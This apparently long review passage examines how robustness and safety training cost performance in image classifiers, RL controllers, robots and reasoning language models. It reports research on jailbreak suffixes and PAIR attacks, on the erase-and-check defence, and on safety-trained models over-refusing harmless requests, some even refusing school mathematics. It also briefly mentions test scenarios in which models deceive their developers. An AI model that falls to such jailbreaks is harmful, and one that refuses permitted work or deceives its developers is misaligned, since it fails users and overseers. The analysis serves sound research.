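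| 0.25 | 99.99% | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 95.4% | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 68.3% | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 1.5 | 49.5% | none | the vote is already wrong |

At σ = 1, the certificate covers only half the distance over which the vote is safe. The formula uses only p, so it must hold for the most fragile classifier with the same p. That part of the gap resembles the looseness of IBP. The loss of natural accuracy has a different cause. The noise hides the differences between classes, and at σ = 1.5 every cat gets the wrong label. On ImageNet, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, Cohen and colleagues measured natural accuracies of 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

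### Controllers trained on interval bounds

The same bounds can train a controller. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, introduced RADIAL-RL, which adds a penalty computed with IBP to the ordinary training loss. For video games, the network estimates the value Q of each action, and IBP gives the range of each estimate over all the false screens in S. If the range for the chosen action a lies entirely above the others, no false screen can change the agent's choice. The penalty is

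sum over other actions y of [Q(a) − Q(y)]₊ × [upper(y) − lower(a) + margin]₊

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers with zero and the margin is half of Q(a) − Q(y).

Suppose the chosen action is worth 10, with a range from 8 to 12. An alternative worth 9.9 with the same range adds only 0.4 to the penalty, because taking it by mistake would hardly matter. An alternative worth 2, with a range from 0 to 9, adds 40. The agent therefore doesn't have to give up much to separate actions that are almost equally good, which removes one source of excess conservatism. The ranges from IBP are still just as loose.

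On four Atari games, this training barely affected undisturbed scores. In RoadRunner, an ordinary agent scored about 43,400 points undisturbed and zero under a weak attack, while the RADIAL agent scored about 44,500 undisturbed and 44,400 under attack. Results on simulated robots were mixed. On HalfCheetah, RADIAL's undisturbed return was 15% lower than the ordinary policy's, at 4,724 against 5,566. The ordinary policy stayed ahead under moderate attacks and fell behind only under the strongest, where it scored 1,484 and RADIAL scored 4,009. On the walking robot Walker2D, undisturbed return rose from 3,635 to 5,252, so ordinary training must have stopped well short of the best policy there.

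Three games with varied levels show how much the performance lost to robustness training depends on which levels are used for testing. The agents trained on 200 levels, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested them without attacks on those levels and on the full range, most of which was new to the agents.

| Game | Ordinary, training levels | RADIAL, training levels | Ordinary, full range | RADIAL, full range |
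|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.20 | 28.03 | 26.09 | 26.08 |
| CoinRun | 8.31 | 7.12 | 6.65 | 6.66 |
| Jumper | 8.69 | 6.59 | 4.22 | 3.85 |

In Jumper, robustness training lowers return by 24% on the training levels. On the full range of levels, the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and in the other two games it disappears. Much of the lost return had apparently come from memorising levels.

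Bounds on single actions do not guarantee the score of a whole run, because changing one action can change everything that follows. Checking every possible course takes exponentially long. Oikarinen and colleagues estimate the worst case by making the agent always take the lowest-valued action that the bounds cannot exclude. By this measure, the RADIAL agent kept its full score in RoadRunner under the weak attack. An agent trained with the method of Zhang and colleagues scored 0, although it earned 44,300 points under an actual attack of the same size. Either a stronger attack would defeat that agent, or the bounds are too loose to show that it is safe.

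### Certificates for language models

A developer that blocks a whole topic to be sure of stopping the dangerous questions in it, as Anthropic did with biology in Fable 5, gets a loosely similar result, because the filter also blocks harmless questions. But nobody computes a bound for a topic filter, and it can still miss a dangerous question in disguise.

Certificates for language models exist only against narrowly defined attackers. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023), Kumar and colleagues consider an attacker who adds up to d tokens (words or parts of words) to the end of a harmful request. Their method, erase-and-check, removes the last token, then the last two, up to d, and passes every version to a safety filter. If the filter flags any version, the system refuses. One version is always the harmful request without the addition, so the suffix cannot help the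 attacker if the filter recognises the plain request. With Llama 2 as the filter and suffixes of up to 20 tokens, erase-and-check correctly labelled more than 90% of both harmful and harmless prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover rewording, translation or role-play.

Harmless requests are now more likely to be blocked, because each has 21 chances to trigger a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged each version with a probability of 0.5%, independently of the others, it would block 10% of harmless requests. The real figure should be lower because the versions of a request resemble each other, but some false alarms follow from the guarantee itself. For example, "How do I blow up a bridge in Minecraft?" is harmless, but removing "in Minecraft" makes it harmful. A system guaranteed to refuse the harmful question with any short ending must also refuse the one about Minecraft, even though an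 attacker gains nothing from an ending that makes the answer useless.

Wider guarantees require more computation. If the attacker may insert a block of up to 20 tokens anywhere in a prompt that ends up 100 tokens long, the filter has to check 1,811 versions of the prompt. If the added tokens may be scattered through the prompt, the filter would have to check more than 10²⁰ versions, which is infeasible.

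## Training that stops short of the best robust behaviour

Training can fail to find a system that is both useful and robust even when one exists. Any resulting loss of performance is excess conservatism. It is evident when a different training procedure improves the same network's scores both with and without an attack. The clearest cases come from simulated robots, where robustness training often reduces the return without an attack by more than half, and a different procedure recovers most of the loss.

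### Two objectives for the same robots

Li, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, trained agents for four simulated robots with two objectives:

ordinary: max over π of V(π)

adversarial: max over π of min over ν of V(π ∘ ν)

V is the expected return, and π ∘ ν is the policy π acting on false observations chosen by the attacker ν. As in their earlier work, they assume that the attacker can never show the policy a state that calls for a different action from the true state. A single policy is then optimal for both objectives.

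In practice the two objectives led to very different policies. The table also includes BARPO, the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. "Worst" is the lowest return under any of six attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary, natural | Ordinary, worst | Adversarial, natural | Adversarial, worst | BARPO, natural | BARPO, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
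| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

In Hopper, adversarial training cut natural return by 32% and raised worst-case return from 79 to 1,001. In HalfCheetah, it cut natural return by 72% and raised worst-case return from −213 to 1,079. BARPO achieved higher natural and worst-case returns than adversarial training for all four robots. In HalfCheetah, BARPO recovered 94% of the natural return that adversarial training had lost, so at least that much of the loss was avoidable.

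Another result suggests that adversarial training converged to poor policies. The adversarially trained Hopper scored 3,156 points under one of the six attacks, about 50% more than it scored without an attack. False readings could raise its score that much only if it was responding badly to accurate ones.

### How the strongest attacker traps a policy

These agents learn by policy gradient, which repeatedly changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the objective fastest. It stops at a stationary point, where no small change helps. Li and colleagues proved, under smoothness assumptions, that both kinds of training approach a stationary point, which need not be the best policy.

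Training against the strongest attacker adds poor stationary points that ordinary training does not have. The attacker barely lowers the return of policies that are already robust, but it greatly lowers the return of fragile ones. If the only way from a poor robust policy to a good one leads through fragile policies, training gets stuck at the poor one, because the return would have to fall before it could improve.

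A small example shows how training can stop short of the best robust policy. A robot without memory passes two junctions. It earns 10 points for turning right at both, 4 for turning left at both, 5 for right then left, and nothing for left then right. An attacker can show it either junction in place of the other. Always turning right is the best policy, and no attack affects it, because the robot does the same thing whatever it sees. Suppose training starts from a robot that always turns left.

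| Policy | No attacker | Attacker that does most damage | Attacker that changes behaviour most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Right 10% of the time at the first junction only | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Right 10% of the time at the second junction only | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| Right 10% of the time at both | 3.79 | 3.79 | 3.79 |
| Always right | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With no attacker, the robot learns to turn right at the first junction, which brings its score to 5, and then at the second, which brings it to 10. Against the most damaging attacker, every small step away from "always left" lowers the score, so the robot stays at 4, even though the behaviour that scores 10 is also perfectly robust.

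Li and colleagues built a toy task with two states and two actions, and found that training ended at a poor stationary point of this kind from about a third of starting policies. They also built a task in which a single policy connects two regions of robust policies, so training can hardly get from one region to the other.

BARPO (bilevel adversarially robust policy optimization) replaces the most damaging attacker with the one in the table's last column. For each true state, this attacker picks the false observation that most changes the agent's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. This change sometimes helps the agent. In the example, the attacker swaps the two junctions, so a robot that starts turning right at the second one gains points. Training can then reach "always right", which remains the best policy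 against either attacker.

Li and colleagues justify the substitution by proving that an attack computed from the gradient of the return does damage at least in proportion to the KL divergence it causes. The proof covers only attacks already aimed at the return, so it does not show that the attack with the largest divergence is close to the most damaging one. In the junction example, that attack can even help the agent. The support for BARPO is therefore mainly experimental.

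The full method, BARPO, also mixes the ordinary objective into training. Without that, the gentler attacker raised natural return over adversarial training by 75% in Hopper, 104% in Walker2d, 156% in HalfCheetah and 113% in Ant, but HalfCheetah and Ant still reached only about 70% of the return from ordinary training. Mixing the ordinary objective into training against the most damaging attacker also restored natural return, to slightly above BARPO's level in three of the four tasks. But worst-case return was then lower than BARPO's in all four, by about two-thirds in HalfCheetah and more than half in Ant. The ordinary objective can therefore restore most of the natural return without the gentler attacker, but the agent needs both to keep its robustness as well.

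Relative degradation, the share of its reward that an agent loses under attack, would not show this improvement. In Ant, the adversarially trained agent loses 3% and the BARPO agent loses 44%, but the BARPO agent still earns more under its worst attack than the adversarially trained agent earns without one.

### Small average errors and fragile decisions

Many game-playing agents estimate the return Q of each action and take the action with the highest estimate, rather than adjusting a policy directly. The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and the sum of the reward received and the discounted value of the best next action. Ordinary training reduces this error on average over the situations the agent meets.

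Li and colleagues (2024) proved that action-value estimates with a tiny average error can still leave a policy open to attack in almost every state. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and action A is always worth 1 point more than action B. The network's estimates are exact except in 50 bands, 0.02 apart and each 0.00001 wide, where it undervalues A by 1.1 points. The average error is 0.00055, and without an attacker, the agent chooses wrongly in only 0.05% of states. Yet every state lies within 0.01 of a band, so an attacker who can shift the agent's reading of the state by 0.01 can make it choose B anywhere.

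Limiting the largest error prevents this. If no estimate is wrong by as much as 0.5, A looks better than B in every state, so no false reading can change the choice. Only states where the two actions are nearly equal in value remain vulnerable.

Nobody can compute the largest error over all states, so the method that Li and colleagues built on this idea, CAR-DQN, approximates it. For each step in a batch of experience, it searches the allowed false observations for the one with the largest error. It then weights the steps in proportion to

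exp(largest error / λ)

With λ near zero, training uses only the worst step in the batch. With a very large λ, all steps count equally.

The table compares CAR-DQN with Zhang and colleagues' method on two Atari games, where an attacker can change each pixel by 1/255. Both methods use gradients to search for false observations.

| Training | BankHeist, natural | BankHeist, attacked | RoadRunner, natural | RoadRunner, attacked |
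|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,317 | 22 | 41,492 | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,249 | 966 | 33,380 | 20,482 |
| CAR-DQN | 1,307 | 1,243 | 49,700 | 43,286 |

Both robust agents started from the same ordinary agent and trained for another 4.5 million steps each, so CAR-DQN's lead over the older method is good evidence that part of the older method's loss was avoidable. CAR-DQN's lead over the ordinary agent in RoadRunner is weaker evidence, since some of it may come from the extra training. The choice of method also matters less when interval bounds replace the gradient search. With interval bounds, the older method scored 46,372 undisturbed and 44,960 under attack in RoadRunner.

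Li and colleagues also trained agents on the average error and on the average squared error, and these agents collapsed under attack in nearly every game. Another of their tests suggests that most of an agent's protection comes from the search for false observations rather than from concentrating on the worst errors. With λ set to infinity, training keeps that search but weights all steps equally, and the RoadRunner agent still scored 36,760 under attack, compared with 48,230 at λ = 1. At λ = 0, the agent scored only about 25,000 with or without an attack, because training ignored most of its experience.

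### Adjusting the weight on robustness

Many robust methods for controllers minimise the ordinary loss plus λ times a robustness penalty. (This λ is unrelated to the one in CAR-DQN.) Engineers usually choose λ by trial and error and then keep it fixed, although an agent may need a different weight early in training than later.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, let the algorithm set λ. The designer chooses a tolerance η, the largest share of return that an attack may destroy, and training solves

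maximise J(π) subject to J(π) − J(π under the worst attack) ≤ η · |J(current policy)|

where J is the discounted return. After each round of experience, the algorithm updates the weight:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (estimated gap − tolerance))

The weight rises while the agent is too fragile and falls once it is robust enough.

The next table compares fixed and automatic weights for two penalties. The first, from Zhang and colleagues, discourages the agent from acting differently on false readings. The second combines the first with RADIAL. Each cell gives the natural return, then the lowest average return under three families of attack.

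| Robot and penalty | Fixed weight | Automatic weight |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, Zhang | 4,903, 3,796 | 4,983, 4,802 |
| HalfCheetah, combined | 5,272, 4,614 | 5,903, 3,728 |
| Hopper, Zhang | 3,555, 1,129 | 2,276, 1,074 |
| Hopper, combined | 2,877, 1,054 | 2,617, 1,487 |
| Walker2d, Zhang | 6,129, 401 | 5,763, 3,866 |
| Walker2d, combined | 4,588, 3,977 | 5,585, 4,644 |

Automatic weighting improved both scores in two of the six cases and worsened both in one. In the other three, it improved one score and worsened the other. The gains in Walker2d were large, but Hopper with Zhang's penalty lost 36% of its natural return and gained no protection.

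The tolerance also predicted the actual loss poorly. With Zhang's penalty, an agent trained with a tolerance of 50% in HalfCheetah lost 4% under attack, while one trained with a tolerance of 20% in Hopper lost 53%. This is partly because the algorithm cannot measure the worst-case gap and uses an upper bound instead. The bound contains the factor 2/(1 − γ)², which is 20,000 when γ is 0.99. A bound this loose can make the agent far more cautious than the tolerance requires. In practice, Andam and colleagues also leave out a term that the guarantee needs, so the agent can also be less cautious than the tolerance requires.

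Designers therefore still have to tune the tolerance. A stricter tolerance did not always help. Under the same attack, one HalfCheetah agent earned 888 points at a 10% tolerance and 4,680 at 20%. The testing was unusually thorough, with 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and robot. But Andam and colleagues reported the score of the agent that did best under attack for each method, so their scores are more optimistic than those of Li and colleagues, who trained 17 agents per method and reported the median.

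Nie, Fu and colleagues take a related approach in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025). They compute one gradient for natural return and another for return under attacks on actions. If the two conflict, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other, then averages the results. Suppose the natural gradient is (1, 0) and the robust one is (−2, 1). Their plain average, (−0.5, 0.5), lowers natural return. The corrected average, (0.1, 0.7), raises both returns. But if the gradients are exactly opposed, the correction leaves nothing and training stops, even if a better policy exists.

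### Adversarial training on a physical robot

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, studied how robustness training affects a physical robot when nothing is attacking it. Their wheeled robot follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises hand gestures that switch the robot on and off. Another maps a laser scan of 541 distances to one of seven movements.

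A gesture-recognition network made 2 errors over seven test scenarios after ordinary training. It also made 2 when trained against pixel changes of up to 1 step out of 255, but 18 when trained against changes of up to 2 steps, even though nobody can see a 2-step change.

The laser network underwent certified training with interval bounds. The certificate guarantees that the robot never drives forward when the scan shows an object within 20 centimetres. At higher safety levels, the guarantee covers more kinds of scan.

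| Training | Accuracy on training scans | Accuracy on new scans | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Safety level 1 | 99.7% | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Safety level 2 | 97.1% | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Safety level 3 | 57.3% | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

At levels 1 and 2 the network fits its training scans but does worse on new ones. At level 3 it fails even on the training scans, either because training got stuck or because the interval bounds left no good solution. The robots at levels 1 and 2 failed only while moving forward, in situations close to those where the certificate forbids it. Language models have a similar weakness when they refuse harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones in their training data.

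Whether adversarial training is a net loss for such robots, as Lechner and colleagues conclude, depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do. The ordinary network completed every scenario, but an attacker could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Level 1 prevents this but fails two scenarios in seven. If a crash is as bad as 100 failed scenarios, and every attack on the ordinary robot causes one, level 1 is worth using when attacks occur in more than about one run in 350. A robot in a private warehouse is probably attacked less often than that.

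In a 2022 follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues tested 456 models on three tasks, using newer training methods and larger networks. In simulated driving, most ordinarily trained networks completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions. No network trained against strong attacks could drive safely, and adversarial training made driving much worse in autumn, a season missing from the training data. On the laser task, every certified network, whatever its size, stayed below the 80% accuracy that the physical robot needs.

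The gesture task gave the most informative results. Lechner and colleagues used a test set of new pictures and measured robustness at ε = 8 on a separate validation set.

| Network and training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, ordinary | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| ResNet101, adversarial, ε = 8 | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| ViT-Large, ordinary | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large, adversarial, ε = 8 | 47.2% | 58.0% |
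| ViT-Large, adversarial with weight perturbation, ε = 8 | 88.9% | 89.7% |

The ResNet101 scores of 41.7% and 43.9% are close to the share of pictures with the "idle" gesture, which is 41% in the test set and 45% in the original data. The network had apparently learned to answer "idle" for every picture.

Adversarial weight perturbation helped ViT-Large avoid that outcome. It perturbs the network's weights as well as the images during training, which favours solutions that still work when the weights change slightly. With the same network, data and ε, natural accuracy rose by 42 points and accuracy under attack by 32, and both scores were then higher than those of the ordinarily trained ViT-Large. The method did not fix the problem for ResNet101 and made it worse for a smaller ResNet.

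Lechner and colleagues still conclude that the loss outweighs the benefit, because their best ordinary model, a small vision transformer, reached 94.1%. That model is the right reference for choosing a model to deploy. The ViT-Large comparison is better for judging how robustness training affects a given network, and the loss had disappeared in that comparison.

### The safety tax

For language models, *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance from before to after safety training, or zero if performance does not fall.

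In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how safety training affects the accuracy of large reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They fine-tuned three of these models, all built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, using 1,000 harmful requests with safe responses. They tested two sets of responses, DirectRefusal, which pairs each request with short, fixed reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long reasoning written by another model. The table gives results for one of the fine-tuned models, s1.1-32B, including its accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate science questions (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH500).

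| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 60.4% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 30.8% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 0.8% |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 31 points, which left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered average accuracy by 7 points and removed only half of the harmful answers.

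Huang and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their description of the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable with this order of training. On a third model, LIMO32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by 8 points without making the model safer, as harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. On DeepSeek32B, SafeChain lowered GPQA accuracy by only 1 point, though it also improved safety less than it did on s1.1. Huang and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, which made them similar to what DeepSeek32B would write.

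Some of the measured tax may be over-refusal, because an accuracy score counts a refused problem as a wrong answer. All 1,000 training examples were harmful requests, and Xue and colleagues' model refused even school mathematics problems after fine-tuning on written refusals. The fixed short reasoning in DirectRefusal may also have taught the model to stop reasoning early. However, short reasoning is not always harmful. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which shorter safety examples gave a better trade-off.

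### Training on the model's own answers

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute much of the safety tax to training on text that the model would not itself produce. They distinguish responses that come from another source, as in SafeChain, from fixed responses that the model wrote under special instructions and is then trained to imitate word by word, as in ThinkSafe.

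Their own method, OPSA, lets the model answer each training request freely. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, reads the request with an added instruction to be safe, or to be helpful if the request is harmless. At every word of the model's answer, training reduces

KL( teacher's next-word probabilities ‖ model's next-word probabilities )

Almost nothing changes where the two already agree. Fu and colleagues chose the safety instruction by trying 30 candidates and keeping the one that most often turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones.

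They tested the methods on five reasoning models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The table averages their results over the five.

| Training | Mathematics and science | Programming | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 63.0% | 54.1% | 0.7% |
| SafeChain | 66.9% | 59.1% | 41.3% | 1.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 67.4% | 60.9% | 17.2% | 9.9% |
| OPSA | 69.7% | 65.0% | 12.5% | 7.0% |

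The average score across all five reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.3 to 67.9 with OPSA, 64.8 with ThinkSafe and 63.8 with SafeChain. This average makes OPSA look better than it is, because gains in programming offset losses elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 10 points on one programming test while its scores on all three mathematics and science tests fell slightly. Safety training is unlikely to have taught it to program, and its answers may just have suited the automatic tests better. On mathematics and science alone, OPSA lost 2.1 points, compared with 4.4 for ThinkSafe and 4.9 for SafeChain. The smallest model lost nearly 6 points even with OPSA.

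The comparison only partly supports the claim. Replacing another model's responses with the model's own, as ThinkSafe does, preserved at most about a point of reasoning performance, though it also made the models much safer. OPSA preserved more, but it also differs from ThinkSafe in which model leads the answer during training, how much information the teacher gives about each word, and how carefully the researchers chose the safety instruction. An experiment that applied OPSA's word-by-word teaching to fixed texts would show how much the model's own answers contribute.

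Fu and colleagues also examined where in a response safety training needs to act. On 500 harmful requests, the teacher and the untrained model disagreed most within the first ten tokens, especially on openings such as "Sure" and "Here". OPSA removed more of this disagreement than ThinkSafe, which left much of it in place. This pattern explains how a narrow correction could be enough. It is weaker evidence about the lost reasoning, because OPSA trains directly on the disagreement and would reduce it whether or not reasoning survived.

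OPSA's better scores on harmful requests do not extend to every attack. It does very well when an attacker writes the first words of the answer, and two of the models resisted every such attempt. But three of the five models did worse with OPSA than with ThinkSafe against PAIR, an automated attacker that revises its prompt after each failure. On the largest Qwen model, handwritten jailbreaks succeeded in only 0.7% of attempts, but for 62% of the harmful tasks, at least one jailbreak worked. The models also refused ten times as many harmless prompts as before, so over-refusal had replaced part of the loss in reasoning.

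Other remedies limit what safety training can change. RPSA freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning while the model learns to refuse. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning on moderately difficult examples, with rewards that a program can check.

Developers can also start earlier. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems to the text from which 6.9-billion-parameter models first learned language. These documents made up about 1% of the text. The share of test scenarios in which a model chose a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, fell from 45% to 9%. Average performance on seven ability tests dropped by at most 4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal tax, but a 4-point drop would be slightly larger than the average drop of 3.5 points that ThinkSafe caused on Fu and colleagues'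 five reasoning benchmarks. The test scenarios in *Alignment Pretraining* also concern an AI system's own conduct, so they show little about refusing dangerous requests.

### Abilities never learned and abilities lost

The robots and the language models fall short for different reasons. An adversarially trained HalfCheetah never learns to run well, because the attacker keeps it from reaching better policies from the start. A reasoning model can already solve the mathematics problems, but fine-tuning on a thousand refusals damages that ability. This damage doesn't require an attacker, since Huang and colleagues trained on harmful requests without any jailbreaks.

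The remedies therefore do not transfer easily from one case to another. Training against a weaker attacker would not have stopped s1.1-32B from learning to shorten its reasoning, and freezing important parameters would not help a robot that has not yet learned anything worth preserving.

A language model's earlier version already answers nearly all harmless requests well, so a frozen copy of that version can be used to train the model to keep doing so, as in OPSA. A controller that trains under attack from its first step has no such copy to learn from. CAR-DQN comes closest to providing one, because it starts from an agent that already plays well and raises the attack strength gradually from zero.

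## What more data, larger models and combined systems recover

A dataset that is large enough for ordinary training can be too small for robustness training. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports a CIFAR-10 network that classified nearly all its training pictures correctly under attack but only 47% of new ones. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the new pictures correctly.

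### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt and colleagues proved that learning a robust classifier can require far more data than learning a standard one, even in a very simple task. Each example has d features, and each feature has one average in the first class and the negative of that average in the second, plus random noise. At the noise level they studied, a single example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack. Any learning method needs roughly ε²√d examples to learn a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε in every feature.

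Suppose there are 10,000 features, each averaging +1 or −1, with noise that has a standard deviation of 5. The learner flips the sign of every example from the second class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as its weights. If an attacker can change each feature by 0.5, the accuracies are:

| Training examples | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | 0% |
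| 4 | nearly 100% | 29% |
| 9 | nearly 100% | 99% |

When a classifier is trained on one example, most of each weight is noise. This noise largely cancels when the classifier adds up the features of a new example, but an attacker who knows the weights can push every feature in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. Averaging nine training examples cuts the noise in the weights to a third.

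Robustness does not always require extra examples. In a second task, every feature is +1 or −1, much as most pixels in a scanned digit are black or white. A classifier that first rounds each feature back to +1 or −1 undoes the attack and needs no more examples than ordinary learning. When Schmidt and colleagues added a similar rounding step to networks for handwritten digits, the networks needed far less data to become robust.

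### How correct examples can lower accuracy

In these tasks, too little data lowers accuracy only under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) explains how too little data can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, even if every altered training example has the right label and a perfect robust model exists.

Suppose the right answer is 4 times feature A, and feature B is irrelevant. Neither feature varies in the training data, so a learner that prefers small weights gives both a weight of 0. Now add a correct example in which A and B both rise by 1 and the answer rises by 4. The smallest weights that fit are 2 and 2, which improves the weight on A but worsens the weight on B. If A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 10, the expected squared error rises from 16 to 44. Adding another example in which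 only B changes would correct both weights and remove the error.

Adversarial training adds many altered examples that constrain a network in some directions but leave its behaviour undetermined in others. In Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, the gap in accuracy on unaltered images between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as they used more labelled images.

Unlabelled pictures also help. In robust self-training, an ordinary network labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures. A second network then trains adversarially on these and the original pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that this method never increases ordinary error for linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data. They also tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and an attack of 20 gradient steps at ε = 8/255.

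| Training | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Adversarial training lowers natural accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra pictures and by 4.6 points when both the robust and the ordinary network use them, so the extra data removed about two-fifths of the accuracy loss. The robust network with the extra data is only 3.4 points below the original ordinary network, but that comparison is less fair because the original network did not use the extra pictures.

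Fitting the hardest examples too closely may also do harm. Wang and Liu (2025) found that successful attacks on an adversarially trained network changed its output scores less than failed attacks did (*Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*). They conclude that the network has learned to ignore the successful perturbations too thoroughly, and train it to change its scores smoothly as a perturbation grows. Another explanation is that the vulnerable pictures already lay close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change in the scores can flip the answer.

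### Generated pictures

A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, can supply almost unlimited training data. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used one to generate up to 50 million labelled pictures in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*. The table shows results for the WideResNet-70-16 network at ε = 8/255, with accuracy under AutoAttack. The first row comes from earlier work.

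| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, natural | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, natural | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 50,000 only | 85.3% | 57.1% | 60.9% | 30.0% |
| With 1 million generated | 92.0% | 65.5% | 70.2% | 38.7% |
| With 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 42.7% |

The loss falls from 10 points to 2 when measured against 95.34%, the figure Bunzel uses for this network's ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. The true loss is probably larger, because that figure comes from a smaller network trained without generated pictures. The networks in the last row also trained for ten times as many passes as the one in the first, but longer training on the original pictures alone tends to make a network less robust on new ones.

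The generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so it added no information about the classes. The photographs must therefore have contained enough information for much better results, but earlier training did not extract it. Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound cannot explain this part of the loss, because it applies to every way of learning from a given set of examples, including training a generator first.

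On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, a generator helped much more when it was trained on additional data. A generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised natural accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. One trained on the much larger ImageNet raised it to 65.2%, and raised accuracy under attack from 21.6% to 31.3%. But TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so the second generator may have learned from full-size versions of some test pictures.

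A diffusion model can also help without generating pictures. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, train a classifier adversarially while also pushing its internal representation of each picture towards the diffusion model's. With only the original CIFAR-10 pictures, this raised a WideResNet's natural accuracy from 84.6% to 89.2% and its accuracy under attack from 55.3% to 57.7%. The benefit seems to come from the diffusion model having learned to generate pictures, because guidance from a classifier trained on noisy pictures gave a worse result than no guidance.

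Their best CIFAR-10 network combines this method with 50 million generated images and reaches 95.1% natural accuracy and 72.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Both figures are higher than those of the average robust model in Bunzel's survey. That average model's natural accuracy is 12.0 points below the best ordinary model's, and this network recovers 7.6 of those points, so at least that much of the loss is avoidable. The survey's most robust model recovers 6.1 points. On ImageNet, adding generated images and guidance raised a ConvNeXt-B network's natural accuracy from 71.9% to 76.3% and its accuracy under attack from 49.4% to 56.4%.

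Pictures generated by diffusion models also improve certified training. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports gains of up to 5.28 points in certified accuracy and a best result of 41.78% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The gains were largest for networks that did much better on their training pictures than on new ones. The generated pictures mostly closed that gap, and one million closed it about as well as ten million.

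### Data for controllers

Robust reinforcement learning can need either more or less data than ordinary learning, depending on which disturbances the designer allows. Shi, Li and colleagues proved this in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2023). They assume a simulator that can sample the outcome of any action in any state. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the samples needed for each pair of state and action, to get within a points of the best possible return, are:

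ordinary: 1 / [(1 − γ)³ a²]

robust, total variation: 1 / [(1 − γ)² · max(1 − γ, σ) · a²]

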